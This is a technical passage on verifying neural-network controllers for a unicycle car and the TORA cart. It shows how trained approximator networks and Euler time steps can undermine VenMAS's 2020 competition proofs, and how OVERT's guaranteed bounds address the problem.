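|---|---|---|
| Position x₁ | 9.5 to 9.55 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Position x₂ | −4.5 to −4.45 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Heading x₃ | 2.1 to 2.11 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Speed x₄ | 1.5 to 1.51 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

This is a reach property, and all four variables have to be inside their target ranges at the same moment.

The car starts about 10.5 units from the centre of the target, below and to the right of it, facing up and to the left. The manoeuvre is awkward because the car has to travel left but finish facing right, to within about 3.4 degrees. It can reverse over the last stretch, overshoot and come back, or turn on the spot at the target. The target is also only 0.4 units wide in the x₂ direction, about 4% of the distance the car has to cover.

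### What VenMAS proved in 2020

VenMAS works in discrete time, so its developers replaced the differential equations with Euler steps. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the position changes by this rule:

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.2·x₄ cos x₃ and x₂′ = x₂ + 0.2·x₄ sin x₃

The rules for heading and speed are already linear. The developers trained two networks, each with three hidden layers of 12 nodes, to approximate the two products. Johnson and colleagues report these sizes but no error bound, average error or training range.

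| Number of steps | VenMAS's answer | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Some starting states do not reach the target | 976 seconds for 15 steps |
| 16 to 23 | No answer | Stopped at 1,800 seconds |
| 24 | Every starting state reaches the target | 37 seconds |

These results mean that in VenMAS's model, the car takes between 16 and 24 steps to reach the target from the slowest starting state. The developers suspect that for deadlines between those two values, Gurobi's usual shortcuts fail and it has to search exhaustively.

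The controller and the two product networks contain 572 ReLUs, or 13,728 over 24 steps. Each needs a binary variable unless the sign of its input is known in advance, as most probably are. When *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same car over 30 steps, only five of the controller's ReLUs remained undecided.

Johnson and colleagues do not state how long each of VenMAS's steps lasts. For another problem in the competition, a car that follows a vehicle ahead, VenMAS covered 5 seconds in 50 steps, so each step lasted 0.1 seconds, the same as that controller's period. The unicycle's steps probably match its controller's period too, which would make each step 0.2 seconds long and 24 steps 4.8 seconds. The calculations below assume this.

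No other tool checked the verdict that year. NNV ran out of memory, and ReachNN*, the fourth entrant, could not handle a controller with two outputs. OVERT computed reachable sets for 21 steps of 0.1 seconds, but its developers declined to judge whether the car meets a requirement written for continuous time.

Methods of the time could have provided the missing error bound. Dutta and colleagues had also used a fitted approximation in this problem, but for the controller rather than the car's equations. For each small set of states, they fitted a quadratic polynomial to samples of the controller's output. They then computed a proven bound on the difference between the polynomial and the controller network, which was at most 0.02 for the car, and added an interval of that size to the polynomial. Their reachable sets therefore account for the fitting error, whereas VenMAS's model uses the output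 of each product network as if it were exact.

### How accurate the two networks are likely to be

A product of two variables is harder to approximate with flat pieces than a sine. When the heading is close to zero, sin x₃ is close to x₃, so x₄ sin x₃ is nearly the product x₃x₄. One way to approximate this product is to divide the plane into squares of side s, cut each square into two triangles, and cover each triangle with a flat piece that matches the product at the triangle's corners. The largest error is s²/4, at the middle of each square's diagonal cut.

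This method needs 98 triangles to keep the error to at most 0.006 over a region one unit wide in each direction, compared with six straight segments for the pendulum's sine. The triangles come from a 7-by-7 grid of squares, each split in two.

The car also covers a larger region than that. Its heading has to turn from 2.1 radians to nearly 0. The nearest corners of the two position boxes are 9.9 units apart. To arrive within 4.8 seconds, the car must average more than 2 units per second, although it starts at 1.5 and finishes at 0.3 or less. The networks therefore have to be accurate over a range of at least 2 radians in heading and 1.7 units per second in speed.

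A network with 36 ReLUs can produce far more than 98 flat pieces, but training must place them where they are needed. An error of a few hundredths somewhere in this region would not be surprising. The competition report does not show whether the real error was larger or smaller.

### Why a reach proof leaves little room for error

When the environment model is approximate, the modelled reachable set may fit inside the target while part of the true set sticks out.

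Suppose that after 24 steps the modelled values of x₂ run from −0.15 to −0.05. The target allows −0.2 to 0.2, so all the modelled values fit. If the approximation makes these values 0.1 too high, the true values run from −0.25 to −0.15, and some true trajectories miss the target.

An avoid property can fail in the same way, but it often has a much larger margin. If the unsafe set is a wall five units away, an error of 0.1 makes no difference. With a reach property, the margin can't exceed half the width of the target, however well the controller performs. For this car, that limit is 0.2 in x₂, 0.06 in heading and 0.3 in speed. VenMAS's answer doesn't show how much of this margin was left, because VenMAS does not compute reachable sets.

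In one respect, a reach property tolerates approximation error better. A trajectory outside the target at step 24 may have been inside at step 22, or may enter at step 30. It violates the competition's requirement only if it stays outside the target for the full 10 seconds. If the modelled car arrives after 4.8 seconds and the true car arrives two seconds later, the claim about 24 steps is false but the requirement still holds.

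### How far a constant error moves the car

The effect of an error is easy to calculate if both models receive the same controls. The rules for heading and speed contain no approximated terms, so the two cars differ only in position. Each step adds 0.2 times the current error to the gap between them. In the pendulum, gravity also multiplies the existing gap, but nothing does so here, so the final gap is exactly 0.2 times the sum of the errors along the way.

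If the network overestimates x₄ sin x₃ by 0.02 at every step, the modelled car ends up 0.2 × 0.02 × 24 = 0.096 too far up. With an error of 0.042, the shift is 0.2, which is half the width of the target. A modelled car at the centre of the target would then correspond to a true car on the target's edge.

| Constant error in x₄ sin x₃ | Shift in x₂ after 24 steps | Shift in x₂ after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
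| 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.20 |
| 0.042 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

These errors are small compared with the terms they affect. At a speed of 2 the product can be as large as 2, so 0.042 is an error of about 2%. The target is three times as wide in the x₁ direction, so the error in x₄ cos x₃ would have to reach 0.125 to move the car by half that width in 24 steps.

In practice an error smaller than 0.042 could be enough, because the reachable set has width. If the modelled values of x₂ range from −0.1 to 0.1, only 0.1 is left on either side, and a constant error of 0.021 uses it up.

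However, a trained network's error is rarely constant. It is positive at some states and negative at others, so its effects partly cancel, and the shift depends on the average signed error along the car's path. That average could be close to zero. But a network's errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so if the car changes heading and speed gradually, the errors may have the same sign for many steps in a row.

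The disturbance w is the only uncertainty that the problem explicitly includes. Over 4.8 seconds with the controls fixed, a disturbance of 0.0001 changes the speed by at most 0.0005 and the position by about 0.001. A constant error of 0.02 in one of the networks moves the car more than 80 times as far, and VenMAS's model does not account for it.

The error matters most near the end of the trajectory, where the true product is small. Inside the target, the speed is at most 0.3 and the heading at most 0.06, so x₄ sin x₃ is at most 0.018. An error of 0.02 is larger than that, so the modelled car can move up while the true car moves down.

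When a real car's speed is zero, both products are exactly zero and the car stays where it is, whatever its heading. A trained network that approximates the products is not guaranteed to return exactly zero for every heading. If it returns 0.02, the modelled car slides sideways at 0.02 units per second, which could carry it into a target that the real car never enters.

### How the controller's reaction changes the shift

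As with the pendulum, the controller reacts to any gap between the modelled and true states, so the headings and speeds of the two cars also begin to differ. The network error acts like a crosswind that affects only the modelled car, and the controller may steer against it.

Suppose the controller steers the car back towards x₂ = 0 at a rate equal to its distance from that line. At a distance of 0.1, for example, the car moves back at 0.1 units per second. With a constant error of 0.02, the modelled car settles at x₂ = 0.02, where the steering correction cancels the error, while the true car settles at 0. After 24 steps the gap is 0.02, compared with 0.096 when the controls are fixed.

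A unicycle cannot correct its position this way everywhere, because it cannot move sideways. While the car stays within the target's limits on heading and speed, its x₂ position changes by at most 0.018 units per second, so correcting a shift of 0.096 would take more than five seconds. The controller therefore has to correct the shift earlier, while the car is still moving quickly at an angle, or turn away from the target heading and come back.

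The controller's reaction can also make the shift larger. If a small difference in position causes it to steer the two cars onto headings 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) apart, and they hold those headings for two seconds at a speed of 2, they end up 0.2 apart, which is again half the width of the target.

The general error-growth formula gives too loose a bound to rule this out. If the error in each product is at most 0.02, the speed is at most 2 and the controller's sensitivity is 2, the formula allows a gap of about 64 units after 24 steps, which is six times the length of the journey.

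In 2025, Akinwande and colleagues computed reachable sets for the car with their tool OvertPoly. With the competition's controller, the set after 50 steps had a volume of 0.000016 across all four variables, compared with 0.035 for the target. They then trained another controller of the same size for the same car, and the volume rose to 36, about a thousand times that of the target. OvertPoly over-approximates, so part of this growth may come from the tool. But OVERTVerify, which computes tighter sets, gave a similar contrast, with volumes of 0.00001 for the competition's controller and 26 for the new one.

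The small set suggests that the competition's controller keeps nearby trajectories close together. Such a controller will usually also limit the effect of a network error, so the shift in VenMAS's model may have been smaller than the calculation with fixed controls implies. The size of the set does not bound the shift, however, because a constant error moves the whole set at once. Even a very small set can also lie across the edge of the target.

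### When other tools find that the car arrives

The first proof about the original differential equations came a year later, in the 2021 competition. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) reports that a tool called JuliaReach proved that the car reaches the target within 10 seconds from every start. JuliaReach encloses the equations' solutions using polynomials with guaranteed error intervals, so its proof needs neither Euler steps nor trained networks.

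To get the precision the proof required, JuliaReach split the starting box into 24 smaller boxes, three along x₁ and eight along the heading, and analysed each separately. The starting headings differ by only 0.01 radians, but over a journey of 10 units this can lead to positions 0.1 units apart if the controller does not correct it.

The JuliaReach team also explained that the analysis needed such precision because, in simulations, the car reaches the target "only in the last moment", that is, shortly before the 10-second limit. VenMAS's 24 steps last 4.8 seconds.

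*ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) states that JuliaReach again proved the requirement for the differential equations, as did two newcomers, CORA and POLAR. The JuliaReach team repeated its remark about the last moment. The other two teams gave computing times of under five seconds but did not say when the car arrives.

In 2025 Akinwande and colleagues verified a stepped version of the car, with 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. If VenMAS's steps were also 0.2 seconds long, the two models differ only in how they treat the products, which OvertPoly and OVERTVerify enclose between guaranteed bounds. Both tools proved that the car reaches the target within the 50 steps, but Akinwande and colleagues do not say at which step it arrives.

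| Year | Tool | Model of the car | Result | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | VenMAS | Euler steps, trained networks for the products | Reaches the target | By step 24, or 4.8 seconds if steps last 0.2 seconds |
| 2020 | OVERT | Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, guaranteed bounds | No verdict | Not stated |
| 2021 | JuliaReach | Differential equations | Reaches the target | Just before 10 seconds in simulations |
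| 2022 | JuliaReach | Differential equations | Reaches the target | Just before 10 seconds in simulations |
| 2022 | CORA, POLAR | Differential equations | Reaches the target | Not stated |
| 2025 | OvertPoly, OVERTVerify | Euler steps of 0.2 seconds, guaranteed bounds | Reaches the target | Not stated |

The later proofs also have limits. JuliaReach treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, whereas Dutta and colleagues allowed it to vary over time. This difference probably matters little, because with fixed controls the disturbance can move the car by at most 0.005 over 10 seconds, though a car that arrives at the last moment may not have much more margin than that.

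### Possible reasons for the early arrival

The arrival times differ by about five seconds, which is too much for rounding to explain. The trained networks are one possible cause, since an error in either product could bring the modelled car to the target early. But VenMAS's model differs from JuliaReach's in at least one other way. It uses Euler steps, which can also change how a controlled system behaves. OVERT's developers found the controller less stable on their stepped version of the car than on the continuous one, even though their steps were half as long as the controller's period.

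A different step length is a less likely explanation. For 24 steps to last 10 seconds, each would have to last 0.42 seconds, more than twice the controller's period. If VenMAS used OVERT's step of 0.1 seconds, the car would have arrived after 2.4 seconds, and the disagreement would be larger.

The teams may also have read the problem differently. In their 2021 report, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge "some disparities in the understanding of some specifications / normalization variables" in two benchmarks, which they do not name. The car is one of only two problems in that year's list whose definition mentions normalisation. For the car, this means subtracting 20 from each output of the controller network before using it.

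Omitting the subtraction would not explain an early arrival, because it would add 20 to the acceleration and change the car's speed by 4 units in a single step, making the car unlikely to stop in the target. A misread target fits the result better. For example, a check of the position alone would succeed as soon as the car drove through the right area, whatever its heading and speed. The 2020 report contains no evidence that the VenMAS team made this mistake.

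Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 competition report discusses the disagreement. VenMAS did not take part in either year, so its developers had no occasion to rerun the problem alongside the newer tools.

### An unsupported proof with a true conclusion

One of the two claims in VenMAS's result is that the car meets the competition's requirement of reaching the target within 10 seconds. Later tools proved this both for the differential equations and for the car modelled in steps of 0.2 seconds. VenMAS's answer on this requirement was therefore correct, but its proof was unsupported because nothing in it connects the trained networks to the true products.

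The other claim, that 24 steps are enough, is also unsupported. None of the later proofs establishes it, since they cover the full 10 seconds. If the steps last 0.2 seconds, the JuliaReach simulations are evidence that the claim is false for the continuous car. But VenMAS analysed only a car that moves in Euler steps, and no one has shown the claim to be false for that car with the true products.

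No published work on this benchmark demonstrates a false reach proof caused by a trained approximator. The 2021 and 2022 competition reports do not withdraw or correct the VenMAS result, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* does not mention it. The published criticism is still the general one from Sidrane and colleagues, which identifies no specific wrong verdict.

A direct test would run the competition's controller with the true products, in Euler steps of 0.2 seconds, from the corners of the starting box and a few thousand points inside it. This would take little computation, since each run needs only 24 evaluations of a small network. If any trajectory stayed outside the target at all 24 steps, the claim would be false for the stepped car, and the size of the miss would show how much the approximation mattered. Repeating the runs with VenMAS's two networks in place of the products would show whether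 those networks were responsible.

If every run reached the target, the claim would be more credible but still unproved. Proving it would take a tool with guaranteed bounds, such as OvertPoly, and a deadline of 24 steps instead of 50.

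## The TORA cart: telling approximation error from time-step error

The car's early arrival in VenMAS's model has at least two possible causes, the trained networks and the Euler steps, and the published figures are not enough to separate them. They are easier to separate in the TORA cart, another problem from the 2020 competition, because it has only one non-linear term, which is small, and its equations are short enough to follow by hand. With one-second Euler steps, the time-step error alone takes the cart out of its safe range, and no reasonable network approximation of the sine term could keep it inside.

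### A cart, a spring and a rotating weight

TORA stands for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator". A spring connects a cart to a wall, and the cart slides without friction. Inside the cart, a motor turns an arm that carries a weight. By swinging the weight at the right moments, a controller can damp the cart's oscillation. Dutta and colleagues used the system to test their verification method, with these equations:

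ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u

Here x₁ is the cart's position, x₂ its velocity, x₃ the arm's angle in radians and x₄ the arm's angular velocity. The term −x₁ is the spring's pull, and 0.1 sin x₃ is the arm's push, which never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The controller is a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 nodes each, and it updates u once a second.

In the competition, the cart starts with a position between 0.6 and 0.7, a velocity between −0.7 and −0.6, an arm angle between −0.4 and −0.3 and an angular velocity between 0.5 and 0.6. All four variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, which is an avoid property.

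### The 2020 proof and a simulation that conflicts with it

VenMAS's developers replaced the sine with a trained network of 16 and 8 nodes and the differential equations with Euler steps. Johnson and colleagues report that the tool then proved the property in 34.85 seconds. In SAIL's *Results of the ARCH-COMP20 are out!* (2020), the Imperial College group announced that it had solved five of the eight benchmarks, including the cart.

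In the same competition report, OVERT's developers describe simulating the cart with the same controller and one-second Euler steps. The cart moved away from its starting position, and the values in their plot reach several hundred, while an accurate solution of the differential equations stays within about 1.5 of zero. They concluded that "the same properties will not hold in both" the continuous and the discrete-time problem.

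For their own analysis, they shortened the steps to 0.1 seconds, which made the cart more stable, though still less stable than the continuous one. They found no violation in the steps they analysed, but the reachable sets in their plot end at step 16, 1.6 seconds into a 20-second requirement.

If VenMAS also used one-second Euler steps, its proof contradicts this simulation. Johnson and colleagues report both results without comparing them. They give VenMAS's control period as one second but not the length of its Euler steps. VenMAS took one Euler step per control period in the pendulum and car-following problems, so it probably used one-second steps here too.

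### Three Euler steps by hand

A short calculation shows what one-second steps do to the cart. Let x₁ and x₂ be the starting position and velocity, and let w₀ and w₁ be the values of 0.1 sin x₃ at the first and second steps. Each step adds the current velocity to the position, and adds the spring's pull and the arm's push to the velocity:

| After | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | x₁ + x₂ | x₂ − x₁ + w₀ |
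| 2 steps | 2x₂ + w₀ | −2x₁ + w₀ + w₁ |
| 3 steps | 2x₂ − 2x₁ + 2w₀ + w₁ | not needed |

For the allowed starting values, 2x₂ − 2x₁ lies between −2.8 and −2.4. Each w lies within ±0.1, so 2w₀ + w₁ can add or subtract at most 0.3. The position after three steps is therefore between −3.1 and −2.1, so every allowed start leads out of the safe range.

The controller cannot prevent this. Its first output changes the arm's angular velocity after one step, the arm's angle after two, the cart's velocity after three and the cart's position only after four. A mistake in loading the controller, or in the constant 10 that the benchmark subtracts from its output, would therefore not affect the third position.

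A moderately accurate sine network would make almost no difference either. If the network is wrong by at most δ, the third position changes by at most 0.3δ. For an error of 0.006, the size that the 2018 pendulum trajectories suggested, that is at most 0.0018. With the true sine, the third position is between −2.87 and −2.43, so the cart is outside the safe range by at least 0.43. For a cart that starts at position 0.7 with velocity −0.7 to stay in the safe range, the network would have to return at least 2.67 at one of the two steps, while the true sine is never more than 1.

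The differential equations give a very different result. Without the arm, the position after t seconds is x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t, and during the first three seconds the arm can change it by at most 0.1(1 − cos t). For a cart that starts in the middle of the allowed ranges, the two models compare as follows:

| Time | Position with one-second Euler steps | Position under the differential equations, for any controller |
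|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 s | 0.00 | −0.24 to −0.15 |
| 2 s | −1.33 | −1.00 to −0.72 |
| 3 s | −2.65 | −0.93 to −0.54 |

With one-second Euler steps, the third position is off by more than 1.5 from any allowed start, which is over 800 times the largest shift that a sine error of 0.006 could cause. In continuous time, the arm is too weak for any controller to push the cart's position or velocity past 2 in the first 15 seconds, but with the Euler steps no controller could keep the position within 2 for even three seconds.

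### Why Euler steps make the cart swing wider

A graph of velocity against position shows the cause. Without the arm, the true cart moves in a circle around the origin, because the spring stores and returns energy without loss. An Euler step follows the tangent to this circle, so it ends outside the circle. By Pythagoras's theorem, a time step of length h multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²).

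With one-second steps this factor is 1.41, so the distance doubles every two steps and grows 1,024-fold in 20. Starting from a distance of about 0.9, the cart ends up several hundred units away or more, which agrees with the OVERT team's plot. Shorter steps slow the growth but do not stop it:

| Step length | Steps in 20 s | Growth of the swing without the arm | Final distance from the outermost start (0.99) |
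|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 | 1,024 times | 1,014 |
| 0.5 s | 40 | 87 times | 86 |
| 0.2 s | 100 | 7.1 times | 7.0 |
| 0.1 s | 200 | 2.7 times | 2.7 |
| 0.05 s | 400 | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 0.01 s | 2,000 | 1.1 times | 1.1 |

The arm can offset at most 0.1h of this growth per step. With half-second steps that is 0.05, while the Euler error adds at least 0.10. The distance therefore grows whatever the controller does, and the cart leaves the safe range within eight seconds from every start. With steps of a third of a second, the cart also leaves the safe range from every start.

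With 0.2-second time steps, the arm could in principle remove as much oscillation as the Euler steps add, so whether the cart stays in range depends on the controller. Even with 0.1-second steps, a cart starting at the outermost point would leave the range before the end of the 20 seconds if the arm stayed at angle zero. A safety proof for that model would show that the controller can suppress an oscillation that the time steps create.

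The time-step error can also be reduced without shortening the steps, because the spring's motion has an exact solution. Over one second, that solution is a fixed linear rule: the new position is 0.540x₁ + 0.841x₂ and the new velocity is −0.841x₁ + 0.540x₂. This rule is as easy to encode in a MILP as an Euler step. If the model also holds the arm's push constant during each second, the push adds 0.046 sin x₃ to the position and 0.084 sin x₃ to the velocity. The only remaining time-step error in the cart's motion then comes from the change in sin x₃ within a second, and it does not grow with the swing.

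### Which step length VenMAS used

VenMAS's verdict can be true of its own model only if its Euler steps were shorter than a third of a second. Otherwise, the theorem that VenMAS is sound and complete did not hold for the program as its developers ran it.

The computing time does not answer the question. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the program would contain 100 copies of the sine network and 20 of the controller, or 8,400 ReLUs, but VenMAS handled more ReLUs than that for the unicycle car in about the same time.

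The published descriptions do not settle it either. SAIL's download page for the VenMAS source code gives no settings for the benchmark. Johnson (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describes rerunning the tools with their developers' scripts and judges VenMAS's results repeatable. This is evidence against a typing error in the results, but a rerun would repeat any mistake in the model and give the same verdict. The scripts are in the competition's public repository, and their settings should show the step length.

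If the steps did last one second, rounding in the solver would not explain the wrong verdict, because the cart leaves the range by at least 0.43, far more than the solver's tolerance. A limit in the encoding is a more plausible cause. The group's 2018 ReLU encoding relied on a constant that had to be larger than any value the network would produce. A constant large enough for a cart near the origin may be too small for a cart hundreds of units away. If a single program covers all 20 steps, a constant that is too small would exclude the true trajectories, and the tool would report a proof. There is no published evidence that this happened.

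### What tools for the differential equations found

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) records that Dutta and colleagues' tool Sherlock proved the cart safe for 20 seconds in the first competition, a year before VenMAS took part. The report gives the safe range as −1 to 1 in three variables, whereas Dutta and colleagues' paper gives it as −2 to 2 in all four.

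In 2020, NNV returned "unknown" because its over-approximated reachable set stayed within the limits for the first three variables but not for the arm's angular velocity.

ReachNN\* could not verify the original controller in 2020 because its bound on the controller's approximation error was too large. Its developers trained a new controller to imitate the old one but react less sharply to changes in the state, and the tool verified the cart with that controller. The proof is useful to anyone who installs the new controller, but it does not cover the original. VenMAS keeps the original controller but changes the environment, so its proof does not cover the original environment.

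A separate version of the benchmark uses controllers with tanh or sigmoid units. VenMAS accepts only ReLUs, so it could not analyze this version. NNV reached no verdict, while ReachNN\* verified the controller that mixes ReLU and tanh units.

The original ReLU controller passed again in 2021. Johnson and colleagues report that JuliaReach split the starting box into 240 smaller boxes, because uncertainty about the arm grows quickly during the analysis, and then proved the property. In 2026, three tools proved the same property, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues.

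| Year | Tool | Controller | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sherlock | original | safe | 19.2 seconds |
| 2020 | NNV | original | unknown | 230 seconds |
| 2020 | ReachNN\* | replacement | safe | 1,226 seconds |
| 2021 | JuliaReach | original | safe | 34 minutes |
| 2021 | NNV | original | unknown | not stated |
| 2026 | CROWN-Reach | original | safe | 2.9 seconds |
| 2026 | CORA | original | safe | 9.0 seconds |
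| 2026 | JuliaReach | original | safe | 65.6 seconds |

The property therefore holds for the original cart, so VenMAS's verdict was correct for that cart. It was still unsupported, because neither the sine network nor the Euler steps had an error bound. If the steps lasted one second, the verdict was correct only because two errors cancelled out, with the Euler steps moving a safe cart out of its range and VenMAS failing to detect that it had left.

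### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

When a tool has "proved" a property that looks doubtful, a single bad trajectory can show where the error arose. The test runs the controller from the same starting state in three models: the differential equations, Euler steps with the true sine, and Euler steps with the trained network. Each model differs from the previous one by a single replacement.

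| Differential equations | Euler steps, true sine | Euler steps, trained sine | Source of the wrong "proved" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the range | stays inside | stays inside | time step |
| leaves the range | leaves the range | stays inside | trained network |
| either | leaves the range | leaves the range | solver or encoding |

With one-second steps, the TORA cart belongs in the last row, and its trajectory under the differential equations stays inside. The three-step calculation is enough to place it there without access to VenMAS's network, because any sine network with an error below 1.4 gives the same result from every starting state.

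Starting the same runs from the solver's counterexample can reveal the cause of a wrong "violated" verdict. If the trajectory stays in the range when replayed with the trained network, the error is in the solver or the encoding. If it leaves the range with the trained network but not with the true sine, the error comes from the network. If it leaves in both Euler models but not under the differential equations, the error comes from the time step.

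The run with the differential equations can also have time-step error, since ordinary simulation software advances in small steps. JuliaReach's developers therefore compute a guaranteed enclosure around each simulated trajectory. Repeating each comparison with the control inputs fixed separates the direct effect of a replacement from the controller's reaction to it.

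## Guaranteed upper and lower bounds in place of a trained network: OVERT and OvertPoly

Sidrane and colleagues argue that finding no counterexample in a data-driven environment model, such as VenMAS's, proves nothing about the original system. They designed OVERT to address this problem. It keeps the MILP format but replaces each non-linear term with guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead of a trained network.

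### Splitting an equation into one-variable functions

A curve in one variable is easy to bound, because it bends upwards on some intervals and downwards on others, and simple rules apply to each. A function of several variables has no such simple rules. OVERT therefore breaks every equation into a list of shorter ones and gives each intermediate result its own name. For example, f = sin(x² + y − log z) becomes:

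a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, f = sin c

The equation for c is linear, so it can go into the program unchanged. Each of the other three equations contains a nonlinear function of one variable.

Products need an extra step because x·y depends on two variables. OVERT uses the identity x·y = exp(log x + log y), which turns one product into two logarithms, a sum and an exponential. The identity holds only for positive numbers, but the speed of the unicycle car is negative when it reverses. OVERT therefore rescales each factor to run from a small positive number ξ to 1 + ξ. If the speed x lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the rescaled speed is p = (x + 0.3)/0.6 + ξ. Rescaling the other factor in the same way gives q. The original product then equals a constant times p·q plus linear terms, so only p·q needs logarithms.

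The car's term x₄ cos x₃ therefore involves four curves: the cosine, two logarithms and the exponential. Each curve has its own upper and lower bounds, and the slack in these bounds accumulates.

### Bounding the sine with secants and tangents

A secant is a straight line through two points of a curve. Where the curve bends downwards, the secant lies below it between those points and every tangent lies above it; where the curve bends upwards, the positions are reversed. OVERT cuts the curve where its bend changes direction, then builds one bound from secants and the other from tangents.

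Sidrane and colleagues work through the sine from −π/2 to π/2, with two straight pieces per bound on each side of zero. From 0 to π/2 the sine bends downwards, so secants form the lower bound. They run from (0, 0) to a middle point (c, sin c) and from there to (π/2, 1). OVERT chooses c to make the area between the secants and the curve as small as possible. This happens when the slope of the curve at c equals the slope of the line joining the two outer points:

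cos c = 1/(π/2) = 0.637, which gives c = 0.881 and sin c = 0.771

The upper bound consists of the tangents at the two ends. The tangent at 0 is the line y = θ, the tangent at π/2 is the line y = 1, and they meet at θ = 1.

OVERT then moves the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small amount, 0.01 in this example, so that rounding errors cannot push either bound across the curve. The result is a band around the sine:

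| Angle θ | Lower bound | sin θ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.510 |
| 0.881 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.891 |
| 1.0 | 0.801 | 0.841 | 1.010 |
| 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 1.010 |
| π/2 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The band is widest at θ = 1, where it spans 0.21. Using more pieces makes the band narrower, and halving the width of each piece cuts the distance between each line and the curve to about a quarter. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces in their experiments to keep the relative error below 2%.

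A numerical routine finds the position of c. If that position is poor, the lower bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because any secant of a downward-bending curve lies below the curve.

In the MILP, the variable v that stands for the sine must stay inside this band. OVERT writes each bound using maximum and minimum operations, which binary variables can encode just as they encode a ReLU. In the pendulum example, each bound needs eight such operations, so the two bounds together need at most 16 binary variables per time step if each operation takes one. VenMAS's sine network for the competition pendulum has 24 ReLUs and can need up to 24 binary variables. Guaranteed bounds therefore do not have to make the program larger, although a narrower band needs more pieces.

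### Keeping the bounds valid at every step

The bounds hold only over the interval for which OVERT computed them. A trained network is also accurate only over a limited range, but VenMAS's encoding does not check that the modelled pendulum stays inside it. OVERT builds the check into its procedure. Before each time step, it computes a box, a range for every state variable, that contains every state the system can be in at that moment, and then constructs the bounds over that box. For the competition pendulum, the first box is the starting set, with angles from 1.0 to 1.2. To get the next box, OVERT uses the solver to find the smallest and largest value that each variable can take one step later.

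While a solver searches for the largest possible angle, it tracks the largest angle found so far and a proven upper bound. OVERT uses the upper bound, so if the solver stops before the two values meet, the box is slightly too large but still contains all the true states.

A drawback of boxes is that they discard the relationships between variables. Suppose a controller has brought the pendulum to states where the velocity is always the negative of the angle, with angles from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest box around these states pairs every angle from 0.1 to 0.3 with every velocity from −0.3 to −0.1. It therefore includes an angle of 0.3 with a velocity of −0.1, although the pendulum's velocity at that angle is actually −0.3. The next box must also cover the successors of these extra states, so the excess grows from step to step, which is known as the wrapping effect.

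The alternative is to keep several steps in one program, as VenMAS does when it unrolls the loop. This preserves the relationships but makes the program larger with every step. OVERT combines the two approaches. In a 25-step pendulum problem, it mostly computed one-step boxes but solved longer programs at steps 10, 20 and 25 to obtain tight sets there. Sidrane and colleagues could not prove the property with one-step boxes alone. For a larger controller, with two layers of 50 nodes, the longer programs raised computing time from under four minutes to just under twelve.

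### Why the proofs carry over, and where spurious counterexamples come from

OVERT's proofs also hold for the stepped pendulum because OVERT's model over-approximates it and the boxes ensure that the bounds apply at every step. A proof that uses loose bounds is as valid as one that uses tight bounds, although fewer properties can be proved with loose bounds.

The extra width also produces spurious counterexamples. Suppose the competition pendulum is at an angle of 1.0 with a velocity of 0.2, the torque is zero, and the velocity has to stay below 0.29 at the next step. The true velocity will be 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.841 = 0.284, so the requirement holds. With the bounds in the table, v can be anything from 0.801 to 1.010, and the modelled velocity can reach 0.301, so the solver reports a violation that the real pendulum cannot produce.

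Tighter bounds solve the problem in this case. Over the narrower range from 1.0 to 1.2, a single secant and a single tangent keep v below 0.856 at this angle, even with the gap of 0.01 added. The modelled velocity is then at most 0.286, and the proof succeeds. Over many steps, the solver has more freedom, because it can pick a value near the top of the band at one step and near the bottom at the next, even if the angle is the same both times.

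If replaying a counterexample from OVERT on the original equations shows that it is spurious, the user has to tighten the bounds and try again. This takes more computing time, but it is less harmful than a false proof, which can lead people to use an unsafe controller.

Guaranteed bounds can also disprove a reach property. Sidrane and colleagues gave the unicycle car 10 steps of 0.2 seconds to bring its position into the target area, with no condition on heading or speed. They tested three controllers, and none of the reachable sets overlapped the target. Since these sets contain every true trajectory, the car misses the target from every starting state. This is expected, because the car would have to cover about 10 units in two seconds. A partial overlap would have been inconclusive.

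### Early comparisons with NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two existing tools, NNV and dReal, on a pendulum and a cart. The pendulum's angle had to stay above −0.2167 radians, about 12 degrees past upright, for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. The cart's position had to stay between −2 and 2 for 15 steps of the same length. They compared NNV with OVERT's own reachable sets because NNV also computes reachable sets. dReal gives yes-or-no results about non-linear constraints, so they compared it with a direct OVERT query that checks only whether a violation exists.

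| Problem | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | dReal | OVERT, direct query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no proof after 483 seconds | proved in 99 seconds | no answer in 12 hours | proved in 77 seconds |
| Cart | no answer in 12 hours | proved in 232 seconds | proved in 12,655 seconds | proved in 79 seconds |

These results show what the tools could do around 2021, and the set-up favoured OVERT in one respect. NNV then supported only continuous-time closed loops, so Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support themselves. They also did not split the starting set into smaller pieces for either tool, although splitting usually helps both.

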